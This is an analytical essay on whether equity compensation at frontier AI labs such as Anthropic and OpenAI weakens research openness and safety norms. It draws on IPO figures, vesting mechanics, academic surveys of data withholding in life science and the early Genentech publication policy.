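# Does Equity-Heavy Pay Erode Openness and Safety Norms in Frontier AI Research?

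## How AI labs pay in equity, and which norms are in question

Equity compensation is pay in shares, options or similar claims whose worth depends on the employer's value. Technology companies have used it for decades to hire people they could not otherwise afford and keep them from leaving. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, use it on a scale with few precedents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, grew within a few years from small research outfits into companies that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and researchers who had taken part of their pay in equity became rich.

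Many of those researchers also make judgements that other people depend on. They decide, or advise on, what to publish, how dangerous a model is, and whether a problem is serious enough to delay a release. These decisions can change the value of the company, and so the researchers' own wealth. This is a conflict of interest, because private gain could sway a judgement, whether or not it does. The people who designed Anthropic's governance evidently had this problem in mind. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before listing, describes a trust that can elect a majority of the board. The trustees are supposed to be "financially disinterested", which the company's researchers are not.

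Whether equity makes employees publish less, go easier on risks or keep quiet about dangers is an empirical question. The answer depends a good deal on what they hold and when they can sell it.

### From grant to sale

Suppose a researcher joins a private lab and receives 48,000 options. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which companies normally set at the share's appraised value on the day of the grant. Her exercise price is $3. Each option is worth $17 if the shares reach $20, but nothing if they never rise above $3.

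On a typical American schedule, her options vest, meaning they become hers, over four years. Nothing vests during the first year, known as the cliff, so if she quits after eleven months she leaves with no equity. On her first anniversary 12,000 options vest together, and 1,000 more vest each month after that. When she leaves, she loses any options that haven't vested. She normally keeps vested equity, though exit agreements at OpenAI once put even that at risk.

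She pays the $3 to turn an option into a share, and she may owe tax on the gain before she has received any money. Because the company is private, there is no open market where she can sell a few shares to pay the bill. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) draws on reporting by the technology outlet The Information to describe how labs ease this problem with tender offers, in which staff may sell some of their shares to investors. The company arranges the sale, controls its timing and usually caps how much each person can sell. If her lab holds one at $20 a share at the end of her second year and she sells 4,000 shares, she makes $68,000 before tax, after subtracting the $3 she paid for each share.

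A year later the lab lists on a stock exchange at $83. She now has 32,000 vested options worth $80 each, or $2.56 million. Another 12,000, worth $960,000 at that price, will vest if she stays for a fourth year. She still cannot sell most of her vested stake, because a lock-up bars insiders from selling for some time after a listing. Lock-ups often end in stages. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. If those limits applied to her vested options, she could sell 3,200 shares on the first day. About $3.3 million would still depend on the share price, including $960,000 that would also depend on her keeping her job.

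Restricted shares are simpler. The company promises her shares outright, usually as "restricted stock units" that turn into shares as they vest, and she pays nothing for them. If the price falls from $3 to $2, her options are worthless, but a restricted share is still worth $2. When the price is far above the exercise price, as it is for most early staff at the labs today, options and restricted shares behave almost alike.

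For much of its commercial life, OpenAI used neither. It began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The subsidiary's staff received profit participation units, which were claims on part of its future profits, with no exercise price or voting rights. There were no profits to distribute, so in practice a unit was worth whatever investors would pay for it at the next tender offer, and OpenAI decided when to hold one. In October 2025 the company reorganised as a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock. This changed employees' incentives less than it might seem, because their wealth already depended on the company's valuation.

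(One kind of stock at Anthropic is not pay at all. The company's Class E shares, which it created for employees other than the co-founders, carry votes on a few limited matters and no claim on the company's money.)

### What staff hold, and what it is worth

Current and former OpenAI staff reportedly sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Wilson counts at least eight OpenAI share sales in five years, which brought employees more than $9 billion. If both figures are right, the October sale made up roughly 70% of the total. Wilson also cites a Carta figure of about $1.7 billion for all share sales by staff of private companies in 2025. That is too little to include OpenAI's sale, presumably because Carta, which keeps share registers for start-ups, counts only its own clients.

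Anthropic was slower to let staff sell shares. Wilson dates its first buyback to May 2025, after investors had valued the company at $58 billion, and a further sale to early 2026, after a funding round at a $350 billion valuation. Staff who sold in the first buyback missed most of the later rise in the company's value.

Then came the listing. Anthropic (2026) sold its shares at $83, and they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, takes the staff holdings from an amended registration statement: around 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, over 1.1 billion other awards, and about 5,300 employees at the end of September. At the offer price, counting the other awards at the full value of a share, the sum runs:

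- options: 1.8 billion × ($83.00 − $2.91) ≈ $144 billion
- other awards: 1.1 billion × $83.00 ≈ $91 billion
- total: about $235 billion, or $44 million for each employee

Fore values the staff's awards at $232 billion and gives the same average. The awards were worth two and a half times the roughly $91.6 billion, before costs, that Anthropic raised in its public offering.

The $44 million average is a poor guide to what a given researcher has. People who have left keep their vested equity, so some of the $235 billion belongs to former staff, while the 5,300 are all current. Early hires also hold far more than recent ones. The average exercise price of $2.91 supports this, since the options must come mostly from a time when the company was worth a small fraction of what it is now. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and that 600 early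 ones have more than $100 million. Fore, citing CNBC, puts at least 400 in the upper group. Taken at face value, the Hill.com numbers put the median employee at around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The 2,500 or so employees below $10 million could hold at most $25 billion in total.

Anthropic's seven co-founders are a separate case. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each holds about 240 million shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price. The co-founders have pledged to give most of it away.

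Press reports of what the whole company was worth that day are a mess. Fore has $1.5 trillion at the offer price. Cameron has a peak above $2 trillion and a close at $1.27 trillion. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (2026) has nearly $1.8 trillion. The share price itself is not in dispute: Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, and Cameron both put the first close at just over $97. What varies is the number of shares. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) takes from the prospectus, the part of the registration statement that goes to investors, a count of about 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the offering. A "fully diluted" count adds shares that do not exist yet, such as those that staff will get from their options. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, had already traced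 the same confusion in reports of the earlier price range of $70 to $78, when headlines ran up to $1.405 trillion. At $78 that figure implies about 18 billion diluted shares. Multiplying out:

| Moment | Share price | On 13.4 billion shares outstanding | On about 18 billion diluted shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | $1.11 trillion | $1.50 trillion |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
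| First close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.30 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| Second close, 20 November | $88.30 | $1.18 trillion | $1.59 trillion |

Nearly every press figure now matches a share count, but Cameron's two figures match different ones. The $2 trillion peak fits the diluted count, while the $1.27 trillion close fits the shares outstanding, almost exactly if one excludes the 313 million shares that Anthropic sold privately to business partners. The price fell 13% from first trade to close, but comparing Cameron's figures directly makes it look as if the company lost more than a third of its value in an afternoon.

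The diluted share count is better for estimating staff ownership because it includes their options. On that count, staff awards come to about 16% of the company. The shares fell by $8.87 between Thursday's close and Friday's, which reduced the value of staff holdings by some $26 billion, or nearly $5 million per current employee on that unreliable average.

Most of them could do little about it. MarketWatch reports that directors, officers, consultants, and current and former staff, excluding founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, four times the value of OpenAI's big sale the year before. The number of people who sold is unknown. More shares from all locked-up holders, including staff and investors, become available for sale on four dates between 15 December and 2 February. A much larger batch of 1.7 billion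 shares follows the annual results, and the rest become available in stages over the following year.

### Staff who can sell on the day

Google and Meta also pay AI researchers heavily in stock, but both are publicly traded, so employees can sell the shares from their restricted stock units as soon as they vest, except during closed periods around financial results. A researcher who always sells immediately receives something close to a cash bonus whose size depends on the share price at vesting, and only her unvested stock still exposes her to changes in that price.

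Her employer's share price also depends on many things besides AI research, above all advertising. An embarrassing safety finding about one model would probably hurt Anthropic's share price more than Google's. So if equity does affect how researchers behave, the effect should be stronger at Anthropic and OpenAI than at Google and Meta. But the companies differ in so many other ways that simply comparing them would be weak evidence. Anthropic's lock-up offers a cleaner test. As it expires, Anthropic's staff will move, on known dates, into roughly the same position as Google's.

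### Openness

Openness here means sharing methods, data, materials and results with other researchers, fully and promptly. Withholding means delaying publication, leaving out results, or refusing requests for data or materials.

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic statement of the norm in 1942, when he described four norms that he thought held science together. He called one of them "communism", though later writers prefer "communalism". Under this norm, findings belong to everyone because they grow out of the work of predecessors and colleagues, and the discoverer's only property in them is recognition. Another was disinterestedness, which Merton attributed to rivals being able to check the work, and not to unusual selflessness among scientists. Such checking deters scientists from bending results towards private gain, but rivals can't check a result that an AI lab keeps inside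 the company.

Scientists have never fully followed Merton's norms. In the early 1970s, Ian Mitroff interviewed scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, and some defended secrecy as a reasonable way to protect a lead. The useful baseline is therefore how much the same researchers would have shared without the equity, rather than perfect openness.

*Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994), by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, explains why scientists would follow the norm Merton described. Dasgupta and David argue that it is difficult to pay researchers for effort, because an employer can hardly observe it. Paying for results is more practical, but nobody can judge a result until the researcher discloses it. A second discovery of the same thing also adds little, so the reward goes to whoever is first. Under this system of reward by priority, scientists gain credit for a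 finding by disclosing it, and have good reason to do so fast. But the system also encourages them to be secretive until they publish, and it leaves the losers of a race with nothing, which is one reason universities also pay a steady salary for teaching.

Dasgupta and David distinguish open science from commercial technology more by this reward system than by subject or method. A chemist at a university is rewarded for sharing the results of an experiment. If she ran the same experiment at a company, the owners would profit by keeping the results secret or patenting them. Equity would make her one of those owners, but the company would want the secret kept even if she had no shares, and a good manager would make sure she kept it.

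### Safety norms

Safety norms are shared expectations that people look for risks, report them, and let them delay or stop work. Researchers' private feelings about risk are hard to measure and easy to profess, so it is better to define the norms by acts that leave a record. Relevant evidence includes whether a lab tested a model for dangerous abilities before release or only afterwards, whether it published the results, including the bad ones, and whether it has ever postponed or cancelled a launch because of them. It also includes what happened when an employee warned managers, a regulator or the public about a danger, both to the warning and to the employee.

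Even a lab's actions can be ambiguous evidence of its norms. A lab that never delays a launch may have ignored the risks, or may have found none that justified a delay. Openness and safety norms can also conflict. Merton's rule would require a lab to publish a method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, which any sensible safety norm would require it to withhold. A drop in publication therefore doesn't necessarily mean that norms have eroded. That depends on what the lab withheld and who benefited from withholding it.

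### Four possible effects, and the same pay in cash

Equity might change what researchers publish, because disclosing a method helps rivals and so lowers the value of the researchers' shares. It might also change how they judge risk, by making it profitable to read an ambiguous test result as reassuring. Someone who has noticed a danger may stay silent because a public warning would lower the share price, or because she would lose her job and her unvested equity. Paying in stock may also attract and retain people who are optimistic about the company or keen on money, which could shift a lab's culture without any individual changing their mind.

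Equity could also strengthen each of these norms. An employee whose whole fortune is in one company has a selfish reason to prevent a serious accident, because it would be terrible for the share price. But shareholders bear only part of the harm a company does. If the damage falls mainly on outsiders and nobody makes the company pay for it, shareholders have little financial interest in preventing it.

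If people weigh the money involved, equity should matter much more for public warnings and launch decisions than for ordinary papers. Anthropic's average holding, an imperfect measure, is about 550,000 options and other awards, or 0.003% of the diluted company. If a paper gave competitors something worth $100 million to Anthropic, an author with that holding would lose about $3,000, which is trivial next to what a well-known paper does for a career. If a public warning cut the share price by 5%, the same person would lose around $2.3 million. But people may not make this calculation, and owning part of a company could also influence them through loyalty or a vaguer sense of being on the team.

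Equity is responsible for any of these effects only to the extent that they would change if the same company paid the same people the same amount in cash. Much of what critics blame on stock options would probably remain, because a lab that paid only in cash would still have competitors to hide its methods from, investors to please and managers who could fire people, and its staff would still worry about their careers.

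"The same amount" should mean the value of the options on the day Anthropic granted them, when they were worth perhaps a few dollars each, rather than their value now, which is about $80 each. Nobody offered these researchers $44 million in cash, and no lab could have. The windfall is an effect of the equity, and so is whatever becoming that rich does to a person.

A cash bonus paid only to employees who stay four years would discourage them from resigning in protest, much as unvested shares do, but would give them no reason to care about the share price. If people with deferred cash speak out as rarely as people with stock, the problem is that leaving forfeits pay, and a lab could fix that without giving up equity.

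## Commercial ties and secrecy in university life science

It is hard to compare equity with cash inside an AI lab, because nearly everyone there has equity. University biology offers more variety. Some professors own part of a company, some take company money for their laboratories and some have nothing to do with industry, yet they work in the same departments and publish in the same journals. Social scientists have been asking academics about secrecy since at least the 1960s. Most of the resulting evidence concerns company funding or patents, and very little of it concerns shares. (Whether money also changes what scientists conclude, as critics say it does in drug trials, is a separate question.)

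### How company money reached the universities

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 made it much easier for American universities to own inventions from federally funded research and to license them exclusively to one company. In the same year, the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium. Biologists had recently learned to move genes between organisms, so a lot of ordinary academic biology was suddenly worth patenting.

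*For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) reports that American universities obtained 434 patents in 1983 and 3,259 in 2003. Their licence income rose from about $200 million in 1991 to about $1.3 billion in 2003. Industry's share of university research funding stayed small, climbing from under 3% to a peak of just over 7% before slipping to about 5% in 2004.

Patents, company funding and shares benefit a professor in different ways. The university normally owns the patent and gives her part of any royalties. Company funding pays for her laboratory and the people in it, and she can't spend it on herself. Shares are her own property. Professors typically got them by founding a biotech company or by joining its scientific advisory board, a panel of outside experts who give a young firm advice and credibility. Stuart and Ding (2006), in *When Do Scientists Become Entrepreneurs?*, count both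 as becoming an entrepreneur and examine how far academics did so because their colleagues already had.

*Promoting University–Industry Linkages in Japan* (Walsh, Baba and colleagues, 2008) includes a comparison sample of 309 American university biomedical researchers from 2004. About 10% of them, or some thirty people, had helped to create a firm. A survey therefore has to be very large to provide much evidence about professors who own shares.

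### Delayed papers and refused requests

David Blumenthal, who directed a health policy institute at Massachusetts General Hospital, led several of the best-known surveys. For *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), Blumenthal and colleagues asked more than 2,000 life scientists at American universities whether they had delayed a publication by more than six months or refused to share results with other university scientists. Almost 20% had delayed and 9% had refused, according to Hong and Walsh. Those who delayed most often cited patents, followed closely by protecting a scientific lead. Those who refused most often cited protecting their scientific lead, then the expense or scarcity of the material, and less often commercial reasons.

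Holding other characteristics constant, Blumenthal and colleagues estimated that the odds of delaying publication were 3.15 times as high for scientists who had commercialised their research as for those who had not, and 1.34 times as high for scientists who had a research relationship with industry as for those without one.

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that 15% of scientists who have commercialised nothing delay a paper. Their odds of delaying are 15 to 85, or about 0.18. Multiplying by 3.15 gives odds of about 0.56, or 36%, for comparable scientists who have commercialised something. Multiplying by 1.34 instead gives odds of about 0.24, or 19%. So the first association is large, though "three times as likely" would overstate it, and the second is small.

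"Commercialising" was defined broadly, so the 3.15 can't simply be read as the effect of a personal stake. As Hong and Walsh point out, Blumenthal and colleagues counted a scientist as commercially active if her research had led to a patent application, an issued patent, a licence, a trade secret, a product under regulatory review, a product on sale or a start-up company. The category therefore included founders with millions in stock as well as scientists whose universities had once filed a patent application in their names, and there must have been many more of these scientists than wealthy founders.

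Some of the link between patents and delay is also almost automatic. In most countries an inventor who publishes before filing loses the right to a patent, so a scientist who waits for her university's lawyers to file will report a delay whether or not she expects to earn anything. The 3.15 figure is mainly evidence about patents and the 1.34 figure is about company funding for research, so neither isolates the effect of equity.

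Eric Campbell, a colleague of Blumenthal's, studied how scientists respond when others ask for the data or materials behind a published paper. The Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* summarises the 2002 results, which come from 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 universities with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health. Of the geneticists who had made such requests, 47% had been refused at least once in three years, but only 12% of geneticists admitted to having refused anyone. One scientist can refuse many requests, which explains some of the gap. Scientists probably also underreport their own refusals.

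Hong and Walsh report that 28% of Campbell's respondents said these refusals to share had kept them from verifying published research, and 21% said they had abandoned a promising line of work because of them.

The scientists who refused requests mostly said that they lacked the time or money to help, or that they needed to protect their own and their colleagues' ability to publish. They cited patents and licences much less often. But scientists who had commercialised their research were more likely to refuse, as were those who received many requests. Perhaps scientists don't like to admit to a commercial motive. Or perhaps those with commercial ties differ from others in ways that make them refuse more, and the money itself has little effect.

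### Consultants and owners

Blumenthal was also lead author of *Data withholding in genetics and the other life sciences* (2006), which covers a wider range of behaviour, including what scientists leave out of conversations and manuscripts. In the preceding three years, 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had engaged in at least one of 13 kinds of withholding. Among geneticists, 35% had held things back from publications and 23% had done so in conversation.

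The two papers analyse different parts of one questionnaire, which 1,240 geneticists and 600 others answered in 2000, so this is not independent confirmation of Campbell's results.

Scientists with industry relationships withheld more data. ScienceBlog's *Studies examine withholding of scientific data among researchers, trainees*, which reproduces the hospital's own summary, reports that withholders more often had ties beyond research funding, "such as consulting or owning equity". This groups paid consultants with shareholders, who would need to be separated to compare equity with cash.

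In the same analysis, scientists who had received formal instruction in data sharing also withheld more. This is probably because universities offered the instruction where sharing was already contentious, not because the instruction made scientists secretive. Something similar could be true of industry ties, so their association with withholding does not establish that they cause it.

*Sharing in Science* (American Scientist, 2002) has the figures that come closest to an estimate for equity. They cover 1,820 academics and almost certainly come from the same survey. The article describes them all as members of genetics departments, but the number is suspiciously close to the survey's total number of respondents. About 79% had some financial relationship with industry, and 35% had one that could enrich them personally, such as company ownership, a board seat or consulting. The first two rows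 below give the percentage who "usually" or "always" withheld unpublished information.

| | No industry ties | Research funding only | Ties with personal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held back at professional conferences | 12% | 15% | 19% |
| Held back from scientists in industry | 16% | 29% | 34% |
| Lost priority to someone else after sharing | 28% | not given | 40% |
| Gained publications from sharing | 43% | not given | 60% |

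Nearly all the scientists with personal-gain ties also had company research funding, so comparing them with scientists who had funding alone nearly removes the effect of the funding. The remaining difference at conferences is four percentage points, which is slight, as the article concludes. The estimate is also imprecise. The percentages imply about 640 people in the personal-gain group and 800 in the funding-only group, which gives a margin of error of roughly four points, so the real gap could be anywhere from about zero to eight points.

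Equity might still matter more than this suggests, because consultants could be lowering the group's average. If a third of the personal-gain group owned shares, and the rest withheld at the same rate as scientists with research funding alone, the owners would have to withhold at a rate of 27% to bring the group's average up to 19%. The data are also consistent with equity having no effect and consultants accounting for the whole difference.

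The lower half of the table suggests a different explanation. Scientists with personal-gain ties had been scooped more often after sharing, but they had also gained more from sharing. They seem to have been busier and working on more sought-after problems. Someone who has been scooped this way has good reason to talk less, whether or not they own shares in a company. Of all the scientists who had withheld results before publication, 67% called protecting their own ability to publish "very important" and 75% said the same of their students' ability, compared with only 21% for agreements with industry sponsors.

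### Contracts that forbid publication

Research funding affects secrecy most clearly through contracts. In *Delay and secrecy*, Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole (2011) used a 2008 survey of German academics. Their analysis of outside funding covers 856 recipients, who reported whether contractual agreements tied to that funding had led to a complete ban on publishing, a partial ban, or a delay. Of the 341 with industry money, 41% reported a partial or complete ban, compared with 7% of the 515 whose outside funding came only from other sources. Delays without a ban were about equally common in both groups, at 9% and 7%.

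Engineers account for much of the 41%. Multiplying out the percentages Czarnitzki and colleagues give for each field yields the following counts of people who reported a ban.

| Field | With industry money | With other outside funding only |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 77 of 129 (60%) | 16 of 51 (31%) |
| Natural sciences | 29 of 73 (40%) | 4 of 177 (2%) |
| Social sciences | 15 of 44 (34%) | 6 of 126 (5%) |
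| Life sciences | 19 of 95 (20%) | 12 of 161 (7%) |
| All fields | 140 of 341 (41%) | 38 of 515 (7%) |

Industry money was associated with more bans in every field, so the finding doesn't depend on engineers alone. But among academics with industry money, life scientists had the lowest rate of bans, which is odd because much of the worry about commercial secrecy has been about them.

Czarnitzki and colleagues tried harder than most to establish cause and effect. They allowed for the possibility that academics who seek outside money differ from those who don't, and still found that raising industry's share of a researcher's outside budget by ten percentage points raised the predicted chance of a delay or ban from about 25% to 30%. They also used two factors that they expected to affect industry funding without otherwise affecting secrecy: gender and how transparent researchers thought the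 refereeing of European Union grants was. These predicted industry funding only weakly, with an F-statistic of 5.3, about half of what economists usually want, so the allowance for who seeks outside money is more convincing.

The money produces the bans through contracts. In an earlier survey of 210 life science companies, which Czarnitzki and colleagues cite, 58% said they typically required academics to keep information confidential for more than six months. A researcher who signs such a contract has to comply even if she owns no shares and disapproves of the clause.

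The link between industry money and secrecy is less consistent outside contracts. Czarnitzki and colleagues mention a 2007 study of American biomedical researchers by Walsh and others, which found no relationship between industry funding and whether scientists complied with requests for materials. Hong and Walsh report from related work that having any industry funding was associated with more publication delay, but the amount made no difference. This is in tension with the German result, in which the share of the budget mattered a lot. A single contract with a confidentiality clause might delay a paper, however small the sum.

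Universities also press scientists to keep their work quiet. *"Open science" meets commercial realities* (2025) draws on interviews with synthetic biologists in Australia. One, identified as K, recalled a university commercialisation office that wanted the research group to "say nothing" until a certain point in the patenting process, though K had to publish and give talks to have an academic career. Another, L, said publication policies pushed researchers to share everything while technology transfer policies pushed them to share nothing, so scientists had to choose a point in between. Some responded by bypassing the commercialisation office. The pressure on K came from the university's interest in a patent and would have existed even if K had no ownership stake.

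### The fear of losing the race

Scientists hid results from one another long before biotech shares existed. Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn as an anagram, which secured his claim without helping his rivals. Rewarding scientists for being first encourages this kind of secrecy, and the incentive grows with the number of rivals.

Hong and Walsh tested this explanation against the commercial one. They first compared surveys from 1966 and 1998 that asked academics whether they felt safe discussing their current work with others doing similar work. The share of experimental biologists who did not feel safe discussing it with everyone rose from 55% to 87%. The share rose much less among physicists, from 48% to 64%, and mathematicians, from 45% to 55%. Many of these people still felt safe with most colleagues, so 87% is not the share of biologists who kept their work secret. Over the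 same years, the share of biologists who worried at least slightly that someone would beat them to a result rose from 63% to 81%, but it hardly changed among physicists.

Secrecy increased most in the fields where researchers' fear of losing races increased most. But biology was also where patents and start-ups were multiplying, so the trend alone doesn't show whether that fear or commercial activity was responsible.

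Hong and Walsh jointly estimated how competition, industry ties and patenting affected secrecy among the 202 academics in the 1998 survey. Each step up a four-point scale of worry about being beaten to a result multiplied the odds of greater secrecy by 2.2. Industry funding multiplied those odds by 6.4, but having a collaborator at a company cut them to about a fifth. Applying for patents made no clear difference in the full sample.

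The 2.2 for competition is the effect of a single step on the scale. Moving the three steps from the bottom of the scale to the top multiplies the odds by nearly eleven, so comparing the 2.2 directly with the funding estimate understates the importance of competition. The competition estimate is also much firmer. The funding effect lost its statistical significance when Hong and Walsh filled in missing answers, and the collaboration effect was only marginal to begin with. With so few people in the sample, neither of these two effects deserves much weight by itself.

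The collaboration result still counts against the idea that contact with companies weakens academic habits. Hong and Walsh suggest that a firm working alongside a professor wants access to wider scientific discussion, so it has reason to let her take part. A firm that only provides money may be treating her laboratory as a subcontractor. If they are right, "industry ties" is too broad a category to be very useful, because it combines collaboration with funding.

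The competition measure has problems too. The survey asked how concerned scientists were that they "might be anticipated" in their current research. A professor with a start-up who fears that another company will patent first would report high concern, and her commercial worry would count as scientific competition. This question and the one about secrecy are also both about feelings, so anxious people may score high on both. Competition probably does cause secrecy, since scientists keep giving it as their reason in surveys with quite different questions, but it is harder to say how much of that competition is over money.

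Young researchers provide a partial check on the role of equity, because few doctoral students own shares. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* is based on a 2003 survey of 1,077 life science trainees, with a comparison group in computer science and chemical engineering. About 8% had refused a request related to their published research. According to ScienceBlog, refusals were more common among trainees with industry support and in highly competitive groups, so both patterns appear among people with little or no equity. The life scientists were less likely to have refused than the engineers and computer scientists, which is another sign that biology is not unusually secretive.

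For *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results* (2018), Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues asked 7,103 academics in nine fields whether they disclosed results before publication. Most did in seven of the nine fields, to get feedback and credit and to attract collaborators. Some also did it to discourage rivals from working on the same problem, so competition can make scientists more open as well as less. Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication* puts the rate at around 75% for biological scientists and 67% for physical scientists.

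Thursby and colleagues attribute 70% of the variation between fields to differences in what researchers believed about norms, competition and commercialisation. Because the figure combines all three, it doesn't show which matters most. It also describes differences between fields, such as mathematics and engineering, so it doesn't explain why one biologist is more secretive than another.

### When commercial ties grow quickly

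A sudden change in policy, such as Japan's, is more informative than data from a single point in time. From the mid-1990s, the Japanese government pushed universities to work with companies. It set up licensing offices and, from 2000, let professors at national universities take management positions in university start-ups. A 2001 government plan called for 1,000 such start-ups, and the universities reached that target in 2004.

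Walsh and colleagues surveyed 1,446 engineering and biomedical academics at 15 Japanese universities between 2003 and 2005. The share doing joint research with firms had risen from 62% to 81% in five years. This growth in commercial ties did not seem to make scientists secretive in general. Only 7% reported more secrecy about ongoing research, and only 4% said they had become more likely to refuse requests for materials. But 30% said they had become more likely to delay publication for business reasons, and 55% were more likely to consider business potential when they chose projects.

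This fits the idea that patents and commercial plans delay papers without changing how scientists treat each other day to day. But the evidence relies on people's memory of how they behaved five years earlier and on their willingness to admit to secrecy. Walsh and colleagues also show that ties to large firms grew by 13 percentage points at public universities, the main target of the reforms, and by only two at private ones. Comparing secrecy in the same way would have been a much better test, but they report it only for all respondents combined. Most of the start-ups were also very young. Shares in a two-year-old university spin-off have only a small chance of becoming valuable, and nobody knows how the professors would have behaved if their shares had been worth millions.

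In a follow-up to Campbell's 2002 paper, published in 2016, Darren Zinner, Genevieve Pham-Kanter and Campbell repeated the questions in 2013 with a new sample of life scientists at the 100 best-funded universities in the United States. The proportions who had refused at least one request or had a request refused did not differ significantly from 2000. The trends on the other measures are hard to interpret.

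However, scientists received an average of only 10.8 requests over three years, down from 19.4, as funders and journals required more sharing through public repositories. With fewer requests to refuse, fewer scientists should have refused any if they were as willing to help as before, so the constant share of refusers may conceal some decline in willingness. Or the easy requests may have gone to the repositories, leaving the burdensome ones that scientists had always been inclined to turn down. The survey's response rate also fell from 64% to 41%, and the scientists who stopped responding may well have been less willing to share than those who still did.

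### Successful scientists attract requests and companies

Most comparisons between scientists with and without industry ties have the same problem, which is that scientists who receive more requests have more chances to refuse one. If every scientist turns down one request in a hundred, regardless of what she owns, someone who receives five requests has a 5% chance of refusing at least once, and someone who receives forty has a 33% chance. Companies naturally seek out the scientist with forty. A survey of whether scientists have ever refused a request will then find more refusers among those with company ties, even though the ties did not make them more likely to refuse any given request.

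There is evidence that refusing requests and receiving industry money are both more common among productive or sought-after scientists. Hong and Walsh report that the scientists who refused requests in Campbell's study tended to receive many of them, and that those in Blumenthal's tended to be more productive. In the German data, academics with industry money had published an average of 26.6 journal papers, against about 21.5 for those with other outside funding only. Careful researchers adjust for publications, and the associations with commercial ties often remain, but the number of papers is only a rough measure of demand for a scientist's materials.

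High productivity can't explain why industry funding and publication bans go together. Among the industry-funded German researchers, those under a publication ban had published 15 papers on average, while those without any restriction had published about 35. Czarnitzki and colleagues think that successful researchers have the bargaining power to reject restrictive terms. The bans may also have reduced the number of papers.

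Weak commitment to openness could also lead to commercial ties. A professor who cares little about sharing is more likely to sign a restrictive contract or start a company because she has less to lose by it. Her department matters too, if Stuart and Ding are right to look for academics who follow their colleagues into business. A department full of founders may have been secretive before any of them started a company. The surveys also don't distinguish a scientist who withholds an odd result until she has checked it from one who withholds a finding to protect her stock. Bioethics Today's *Research Secrecy Revealed* criticizes the 2006 studies for not trying to separate defensible withholding from the worrying kind.

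None of these surveys isolated the effect of equity. Doing so would require following scientists before and after they acquired shares, or comparing scientific advisers paid in stock with similar advisers paid in cash. The best-supported finding is that companies that fund research often require some secrecy in return. The evidence that patenting delays publication is nearly as strong, and scientists most consistently cite fear that competitors will beat them as their reason for secrecy. The evidence on equity is a small difference in how often scientists withheld information at conferences, and the group that included equity holders also included an unknown number of consultants.

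Even a good estimate for professors would apply poorly to AI labs. A professor with shares still depends on a university that rewards her for publishing, so her shares and her job give her conflicting incentives, and she mostly decides for herself what to say at a conference. An AI lab employee gets her salary and shares from the same company, which can tell her not to publish.

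## Why biotech firms let their scientists publish

*How to Share “A Really Good Secret”* (Nelson, 2016) cites research that placed two early biotech firms, Genentech and Chiron, among the most visible organisations in molecular biology, judged by their papers and the citations to them. The early biotech firms paid scientists partly in stock, had little to sell except knowledge, and were racing rivals to the same genes. They should have been very closed if owning shares made researchers secretive.

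### Patent, then publish

The biochemist Herbert Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in California in 1976. Boyer wanted to hire young academics and, as Genentech quotes him, believed that "if we let them publish, they'll come." In the DNA Learning Center interview *Genentech's company policy, Herbert Boyer*, he recalls that Swanson was reluctant. Boyer complained that he didn't know the scientists at the older drug companies, who published little and took no part in the scientific community.

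The founders compromised on "patent, then publish". Researchers first took publishable results to the company's lawyers, who filed a patent application. By Genentech's account, this normally delayed a paper by days or weeks. Boyer knew the risk of publishing first, because he and Stanley Cohen had published their gene-splicing method before the university applied for a patent, and so lost protection outside the United States. By 1985, when regulators approved its first product, Genentech had 117 patents and almost 2,000 applications pending. Licences had provided much of its early revenue.

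Genentech and Cetus published a great deal but also withheld things, so a company's account of its own openness deserves some suspicion. Nelson, who studied 46 interviews and 58 oral histories from biotechnology and digital audio, describes how the Genentech scientist Herbert Heyneker presented a new protein at a meeting, with a competitor from Abbott in the audience, but left out its DNA sequence. At Cetus, where Kary Mullis invented a now universal method for copying DNA, a research director worried both that a prospective business partner might want to delay the paper and that someone outside the firm might publish first.

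Some early Genentech scientists cared little about their shares. David Goeddel's job offer let him buy 500 at about a dollar each. In the DNA Learning Center's *Stock in Genentech, David Goeddel*, he recalls asking whether he could just have his salary. Swanson told him he would be glad of the stock one day and offered him a company loan to buy it. Interest grew as the listing approached, and scientists began multiplying their shares by the rumoured price. Genentech sold a million shares at $35 in October 1980, and the stock closed its first day at $71.25.

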